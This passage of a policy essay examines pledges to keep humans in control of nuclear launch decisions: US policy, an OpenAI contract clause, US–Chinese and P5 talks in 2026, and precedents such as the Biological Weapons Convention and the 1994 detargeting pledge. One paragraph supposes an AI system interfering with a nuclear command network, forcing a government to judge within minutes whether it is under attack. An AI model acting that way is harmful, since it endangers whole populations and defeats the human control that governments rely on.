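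OpenAI's clause gives the human-in-the-loop policy some contractual force, which is more than section 1638 does. But the clause depends on that policy, so if a president dropped the requirement for a human, the contract's limit would probably disappear too. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, asked in a January 2026 strategy memo for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", and the law on AI in nuclear command is mainly a sentence about what "should not" happen. Basumallik and colleagues quote another line from the memo, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

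Suppliers would also struggle to enforce a stricter clause, because they may not be able to see how staff use a model on a secret network. A supplier could train its model to refuse requests for nuclear strike recommendations, which would work without monitoring. But the Pentagon could then turn to a competitor, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered it to speed up its purchases of advanced models "from multiple vendors". A limit that every major supplier adopted would be harder to avoid, though the armed forces could still adapt a model with public weights.

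### What rivals could do without inspections

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, suggests judging the new US–Chinese arrangements on AI as confidence-building measures rather than as arms control. Such measures are voluntary and need no inspectors. They aim to prevent accidents and misreadings by making each side less secretive and helping the two communicate.

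For nuclear command, the two governments could begin by agreeing on what counts as human control, as Jiang has proposed. They could then exchange statements of doctrine covering, for example, whether an officer must confirm a missile warning before it reaches the leadership. Engineers could compare how they test software for false alarms without naming the systems they test. None of this would prove that either government was telling the truth, but a detailed description is harder to fake consistently than a single sentence because intelligence agencies can compare it with what they see in exercises and procurement.

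Notification and crisis links matter more once something has gone wrong. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the affected government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to the experts whose proposals AsiaOne reported. A prompt message from the rival could help, although a government that had attacked deliberately would also claim a malfunction. The message would be more convincing if it included useful information, such as the technical details needed to block the program.

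The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals to exchange notifications. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, is working on a modern equivalent called CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working in a crisis. Three of its staff argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before they have to rely on such a system. This is sensible, since officials may not trust messages from a channel they have never used.

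### Talks in 2025 and 2026

Governments have discussed AI and nuclear weapons separately, but there is no public record of them discussing the two together in any detail. The US–Chinese channel on AI that opened in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that the talks were frozen for two years, until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them. In the meantime, both countries declined to join the declaration of an international military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

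The US and China first held their new dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and said nothing about military matters. The US Treasury Secretary has spoken for the American side. Trade officials can set up a channel for AI incidents, but discussing how a launch warning is confirmed would require people from the armed forces and the nuclear agencies.

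The United States and China planned another session of AI talks by the end of November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether the two governments held a session separate from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen.

P5 officials also met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to diplomats who spoke anonymously to the Arms Control Association. The five states have held these consultations since 2010 to explain their doctrines to one another, which makes them the most natural place to discuss human control. France, the current chair, announced in April that it would urge the others to discuss strategic risks, the production of nuclear material, the test ban and strategic stability. AI was not on that list,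 though it could come up under strategic risks. None of the five governments has said what they discussed in October.

The three-way dialogue on nuclear risks that the presidents announced in Shenzhen could be another opportunity. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two first make deep cuts in their arsenals. That may make talks about AI easier, because China could discuss how it controls its weapons without discussing how many it has. But Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) notes that the dialogue still has no venue or agenda, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that Putin himself said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

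### Two promises that nobody could check

States have made unverifiable promises about weapons before. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided for no inspectors. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stock. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted to it in 1992.

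The Americans kept the promise, having already decided they did not need what they were giving up, while the Soviet government broke it because it saw an advantage and expected to get away with it. The case also shows that a large secret programme can be exposed without inspectors, though this took well over a decade and depended on a defector. A change to warning software might involve only a few dozen people, so there would be fewer potential defectors.

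The 1994 agreement on missile targets is a closer match because it also concerned data inside a command system. Bill Clinton and Yeltsin promised that by the end of May their countries would no longer aim strategic missiles at each other. The Americans set their land-based missiles to target the open ocean. Neither side could check the other's computers, and Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, pointed out that crews could restore the old targets within seconds.

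The American and Russian promise to stop aiming missiles at each other did some good, since an American missile launched by accident would probably have landed in the sea. But it gave no protection against a deliberate attack or one based on a false warning, because the crews would have restored the real targets before launching. Clinton nevertheless told audiences for years that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children. A leader could oversell a pledge of human control in the same way, and voters would have no way to tell.

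### What an uncheckable promise is worth

In October 2026 the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against nuclear testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". By that standard, the US pledge to keep a human in the loop is worth even less, because the test ban at least has a monitoring network. Yet only North Korea has openly exploded a nuclear device since 1998, even though the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. States can evidently keep to a norm that is hard to verify, at least while they see little to gain from breaking it.

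A state that breaks a pledge may also face few consequences. Fifty-two days after the P5 leaders affirmed in January 2022 that a nuclear war must never be fought, Russia invaded Ukraine and, as Croucher recounts, began hinting at nuclear use. Russia has kept to the literal words of the pledge, since it has not used a nuclear weapon. But in November 2026 Putin endorsed the same sentence again, and the other two leaders accepted it. This suggests that breaching a human-control pledge might not cause lasting outrage.

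The better argument for the pledges is their effect inside the governments that make them. In the United States, the 2022 sentence led to an instruction to agencies in 2024, and OpenAI's contract now relies on policies of this kind. Congress also wrote a weaker version of the principle into law. Each gives someone a reason to object when a programme manager wants to remove a person from the process. This does not prove that anyone has objected, or that the Pentagon has cancelled or redesigned a system as a result. Outsiders cannot see whether similar instructions exist in Russia or China.

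How much verification matters also depends on what a state has promised. A government wants to prevent an accidental launch whatever its rivals do, so it may well keep a narrow promise about the final decision without inspectors. It has far less reason to keep a promise that would put it at a disadvantage if a rival cheated, such as a moratorium on fast warning software or a ban on AI-enabled attacks against command systems. Governments would probably demand proof of compliance before accepting such limits, but they have almost no way to provide it for software.
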